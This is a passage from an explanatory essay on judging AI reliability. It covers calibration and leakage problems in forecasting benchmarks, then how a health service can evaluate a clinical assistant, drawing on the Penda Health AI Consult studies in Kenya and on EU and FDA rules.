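Neither the July ForecastBench report nor the account of the Cup includes a separate calibration result. Their scores reward calibration and discrimination together, so a forecaster can make up for weakness in one with strength in the other.

Take a set of yes-or-no questions with even odds. One forecaster always answers 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another picks a side at 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which gives

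0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

The first is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The second is overconfident by 20 points, but lowering its 90% forecasts to 70% would reduce its score to 0.21.

Calibration figures alone would also mislead, because they can rank the better forecaster lower. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 does. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her ECE is about 0.01 instead of zero, because one of the five won, when her forecasts implied an average of half a winner among them. But her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099. A single conclave is also far too small a sample for judging calibration. A health service that wanted to use these systems'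 probabilities in a threshold rule would need the individual forecasts and outcomes rather than leaderboard rankings.

### News and market prices

Crowd forecasts account for much of the models' success. In the 2024 results, Claude's Brier score improved from 0.136 to 0.122 when it was shown crowd forecasts, and the whole gain came from market questions. The scoring method produced part of this gain, because the benchmark scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast, which a model could approximate by copying the earlier forecast it was shown.

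Dominus used only resolved questions and found a larger effect. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same market questions with and without the price:

| Forecaster | Market index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

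The typical baseline model was barely better than chance without the price. It improved when given the price, but would have done better still by repeating the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, beat it if tested alone, which Dominus considers fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

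A model's forecast may be close to the prediction-market price because the model copied it, or because two good forecasters should often agree. Either way, a model that adds no information beyond the price is of no use to someone who can look the price up, and it may fail where there is no market, such as when assessing a patient's chest pain. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing models the crowd forecast and measuring how much they improve on it.

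The evidence is mixed on whether news helps models forecast. Karger and colleagues found that recent articles did not improve the 2024 models' forecasts, and Claude's score was slightly worse with them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system built around search, argues that effective search is probably the most important part of forecasting. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found large gains from relevant text on bets about which words executives would use in calls with investors.

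These results are compatible. Claude already had the crowd forecast when the news was added, and a market price reflects most public news, so a summary of the same articles could add little. Retrieval in 2024 was also cruder. Cassi's current system breaks each question into parts, searches for each, filters the results by date and relevance, and combines several models' forecasts. The institute's report doesn't show how much each step adds.

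### How tests on past events leak the answer

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often run a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events, supposedly using only information available by a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues show several ways backtests fail.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose a 2025 backtest uses only settled questions, and one of them, written in 2021, asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. Questions written from news reports after the events have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

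Date-limited searches can also leak later information. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page about its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Publishers update pages without changing the date. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine chooses and ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

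Finally, the model may recall the outcome from its training data. GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff was October 2023, but when told that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Biden and Xi that month. The date could have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a visit. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes the same problem in economics. If a model's training data covers 2022, it doesn't have to infer from a central bank's 2021 statement that inflation will rise.

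A little leakage can change a ranking. *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.108 in a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system's developers measured leakage in 1.65% of search results. Leaks that gave away the answers to just 2.7% of otherwise typical questions would account for the whole lead. The developers also ran a live test, but its 64 markets were too few to show whether the system or the market forecast better. Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out inflation from leakage, which is a good reason to give live tests much more weight, but they don't claim to have proved that it affected any published score.

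### From forecasts to diagnoses and legal opinions

Forecasting platforms choose clear questions that can be settled by a set date, whereas patients' questions are often vague and hard to settle. Platform users also prefer certain topics, such as sports and cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, so the crowd is already nearly certain of the outcome. The platforms' official outcomes are sometimes wrong, and Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or disputed ways.

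A single event, such as an election or a pandemic, can decide dozens of questions at once, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

Misjudging the probability of a rare disaster hardly affects a forecaster's expected Brier score. If an event has a 1% chance and she says 0.1%, her expected score is worse by only 0.009², or about 0.00008, which no leaderboard would detect. But the same error can change a decision. With the earlier losses of 1,000 for a missed heart attack and 5 for a referral, the assistant should refer a patient whose chance of a heart attack is 1%, because sending him home has an expected loss of 10. If it estimates the chance at 0.1%, it would calculate an expected loss of 1 and send him home.

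Doctors and lawyers also need conditional forecasts. A doctor choosing between two drugs wants to know what would happen to this patient under each, and a lawyer wants to know how a court would rule if her client sued. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The systems have probably improved since, but the institute is still working on a benchmark to measure by how much. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because the patient takes only one of the drugs and most disputes never reach a judge.

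## Assessing a system for high-stakes use

A health service may never learn whether a given piece of its assistant's advice was right, whereas forecasting platforms eventually learn the answers to most of their questions. The service therefore has to arrange its own checks, before and after patients start using the assistant. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence.

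### The decision, the errors and the cases

The health service first identifies the decision, which here is whether a patient should stay at home, see a doctor this week or call an ambulance. It then lists the possible errors and how serious each would be, which also determines the threshold for acting on an answer. It should do this before seeing any results, because managers who have just seen a score of 97% will be tempted to dismiss the other 3%. This step catches a system that has a good average but makes a few disastrous errors. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer as a failure if the assistant broke a rule to get it, for instance by opening another patient's record. They would count it as a success if the assistant noticed that it lacked information and passed the case to a person.

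Next, the service collects real messages from past patients, with the misspellings and omissions left in. A random sample shows how well the assistant handles the local mix of cases, but it contains few rare ones. If one patient in 500 is having a heart attack, a random sample of 1,000 messages will include only about two heart attacks. The service should add perhaps 100 messages from past heart attack patients and report those results separately. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 20% of heart attacks and 2% of everything else. Its overall error rate is 0.998 × 2% + 0.002 × 20%, or 2.04%, so the errors on heart attacks barely change the average.

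Clinicians then grade the advice without knowing whether the assistant or a colleague wrote it, which keeps their opinion of AI out of the marks. Two of them should grade some of the same cases independently, to show how far the grades depend on the grader. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between graders. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had pairs of physicians review the same visits for diagnostic errors and found a kappa of 0.23. If each physician finds an error in about 32% of visits, chance agreement is 0.32² + 0.68², or 56%, so a kappa of 0.23 means they agreed on about two thirds of visits. A service whose graders disagree that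 often can't establish that its assistant is 99% accurate. It first has to find out whether the graders are careless, the instructions are vague or the cases have no single right answer.

### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the graders find no severe error in n independent cases. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

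(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Clean cases | Upper bound on severe errors | Errors this allows per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Three hundred cases without a severe error support only the claim that the assistant's severe error rate is below 1%. A single severe error among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%. The bound applies separately to each kind of case, so 100 heart attacks handled without a severe error support a bound of 3% for heart attacks, however many colds the assistant has handled well. Rewordings of the same message don't count as separate cases.

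The formula also assumes that graders recognize severe errors. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that comments on clinicians' notes. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an early version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough documentation, which gives an upper bound of about 3%. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the same version and found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of them.

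At that rate, 99 clean cases in a row would occur about once in 3,000 attempts, so the audit's result wasn't just luck. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, though their cases may also have differed. The panel had major safety concerns about only 2.5% of the records, and at that rate 99 clean cases in a row would occur about 8% of the time.

### Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

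If the health service wants a nurse to approve the assistant's advice before the patient sees it, it has to test the assistant and the nurse together, as the Oxford trial tested models together with members of the public. This kind of test shows when people misunderstand good advice or approve bad advice.

Experiments give little reason to assume that a reviewer will stop most errors. In one study, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

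| Radiologist's experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't predict what happens in a clinic, because the AI was simulated and nobody would deploy a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. Older evidence on real software is less extreme. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Explaining recommendations doesn't reliably solve the problem, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase users' trust in wrong recommendations.

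Reviewers also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

At Penda, the panel judged that clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations. The clinicians' review therefore helped but was not a reliable safeguard, cutting the share of visits affected by harmful advice from 7.8% to 4.6%. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. Clinicians were no better at using the tool to correct their own mistakes. The panel had safety concerns about the clinicians' initial notes in 547 visits, and the advice reduced the risk in about a fifth of those.

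A health service can test how its own nurses handle a model's advice by planting known errors in that advice during a supervised test with made-up patients. It should count both the errors the nurses stop and the good advice they overrule. The errors should be about as rare as the service expects in use, since nurses who know a third of the advice is wrong will presumably read it more carefully.

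### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the assistant reads live cases and records its advice, but nobody sees the advice until later. Clinicians work as usual, and the service then compares the advice with what they did and what happened to the patients. This catches problems that tests on past cases can miss, such as a new mix of patients, missing data or too many alerts. It also provides recent local results for correcting the assistant's confidence. A silent trial can't show how people will react to the advice.

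The service then releases the assistant to a small group, to limit the damage from anything the earlier steps missed. Penda's experience suggests that those steps usually miss something. Its testers had already fixed a fault in which closing an alert could trigger another. But once many clinicians were using AI Consult at the same time, its responses slowed so much that they often arrived too late, and Penda discovered this only by sending people to watch clinicians at work. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, so even a fast warning would not have helped.

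### Auditing the advice that nobody questioned

After release, staff pay most attention to the cases that the assistant refers to them. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 patients a month, advises 9,000 of them with high confidence and refers the other 1,000. It is wrong on 2% of the confident cases and would have been wrong on 30% of the referred ones. Staff who check only the referred cases will find 300 errors that never reached a patient and miss all 180 that did.

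The referred cases also won't show whether the assistant's confident advice has become worse. If a new guideline makes some of that advice out of date and the error rate for confident advice rises to 6%, 540 patients a month will get wrong advice. A random audit of 300 accepted cases would find about 6 errors before the change and 18 after it.

A random audit can also miss rare errors. If one in 1,000 accepted cases contains a severe error, an audit of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one, so staff and patients need a way to report incidents. Pan and colleagues warn that incident counts don't give a rate unless someone records how often people used the system. Many errors also go unreported. During the study by Korom and colleagues, Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports for roughly 40,000 visits, while physicians who read a sample of the notes found diagnostic errors in about a third.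 Most of those errors presumably caused no visible harm.

As Pan and colleagues argue, the service has to repeat the relevant tests after a change to the prompt, a tool or the document collection, as well as after a change of model. Strictly, the count of clean cases goes back to zero after each change. A service that reviews 300 cases a month and gets a new model every month can never show that severe errors are rarer than 1%, unless it assumes that the versions behave alike. It can at least run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and examine every answer that got worse.

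### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The 2025 study by Korom and colleagues is the best-known evidence from live use. It tested a tool called AI Consult at Penda's clinics, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship provide most of the care. The tool sent clinicians' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could ignore its advice. From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and ran it for the others without showing them the output. The study covers 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

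A panel of 108 physicians graded notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The results are for the main period, from March onward. The error rates are calculated from the relative and absolute reductions the study reports.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, no tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
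| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The reductions are meaningful, but graders still found a treatment error in about half the visits with the tool. In the first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. The median visit also took longer, at 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

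Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also an odd guide to the quality of care, because those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%).

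OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and the writing, and selected the physicians who did the grading. Random assignment and blind grading limit how far this could bias the results. A bigger worry is that the physicians graded notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured outcomes more carefully in a follow-up trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, but the two groups were spread unevenly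 across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in favour of the tool. The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect or slight harm.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a smaller benefit. Some control clinicians may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial, and this would have narrowed the difference. The tool looked much better in written tests. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that leading models outperformed local clinicians on written Kenyan cases and describes a similar result from Rwanda.

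The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases its more favourable headline on a review of 2,000 sets of notes, in which experts more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the better ratings may partly reflect the quality of the model's writing. Correct use of antibiotics and the treatment of high blood pressure did not measurably change.

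The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool. With 4,693 patients in that group, the 3/n bound on such harm is about 0.064%. That rate would allow about 250 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The Gates Foundation funded this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

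### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure and does not mention calibration. These requirements don't yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

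In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. It and other regulators have published principles that call for representative data, independent test sets, performance information for users and monitoring after release. Its 2024 guidance on change control plans lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to an AI device and how it will test them, instead of seeking a new authorization for each change.

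Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that rules of this kind effectively demand calibrated uncertainty. Their company is developing an alternative to language models for such decisions. They link calibration to the EU's act, the medical-device principles and American guidance for banks, but none of the requirements in their summary mentions it. The banking guidance comes closest, because it calls for an analysis of how a model's outputs compare with actual outcomes. A developer could apparently report accuracy to a European regulator without checking whether the assistant's stated confidence is calibrated. A health service that intends to act on that confidence should therefore require calibration results in its contract.

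Some systems fall outside these regimes altogether. Kenya's medical-device regulator decided that AI Consult was not within its remit.

### Trials first or monitored use

Some developers and clinicians think waiting is the greater danger. In its account of the Penda project, OpenAI complains that clinics are slow to adopt models that already perform well. Njeri, a Kenyan clinical officer, said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a heart defect in a baby who would otherwise have gone home.

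In the study by Korom and colleagues, a young adult in the group without AI Consult came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and later died. The tool was running silently and had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. Reviewers thought that acting on the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. The case shows that a silent trial can harm patients, although the alerts look more decisive in hindsight than they would have at the time, since about 40% of visits in that group ended with a red alert outstanding.

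Those who want trials first can cite evidence from the same clinics. A commentary in Devex, an international development outlet, urged caution after the 2025 results, and the randomized trial later found no clear benefit to patients. Agweyu and colleagues had also found that clinicians adopted more than half of the early version's harmful advice, and they called for trials to confirm that patients benefit. A clinic that adopts a tool because it improves notes may put money and attention into something that doesn't make people healthier.

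The trial gives a rough idea of the effect of a year's delay. Its estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If that held for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits, waiting a year would mean about 2,000 extra treatment failures, with a range from 5,200 extra to 400 fewer. Many of these failures would be minor, such as a second visit for the same cough.

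Trials are also slow compared with the pace of new models. This one enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, but its results were published about a year later, when GPT-4o was already out of date. A trial can't settle whether a system causes rare harms either, because detecting a modest difference in hospitalizations and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Even a system that has passed a trial therefore needs monitoring after release.

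Much of the disagreement disappears when a service can release a tool to randomly chosen clinicians, as Penda did in 2025. Half of the clinicians get it at once, and the others provide a fair comparison. Random release makes most sense when a trained person makes the final decision and the service can withdraw the tool quickly. The case for a trial before release is stronger for an assistant that advises patients directly, because no clinician can catch a wrong answer before a patient acts on it, for example by staying at home.
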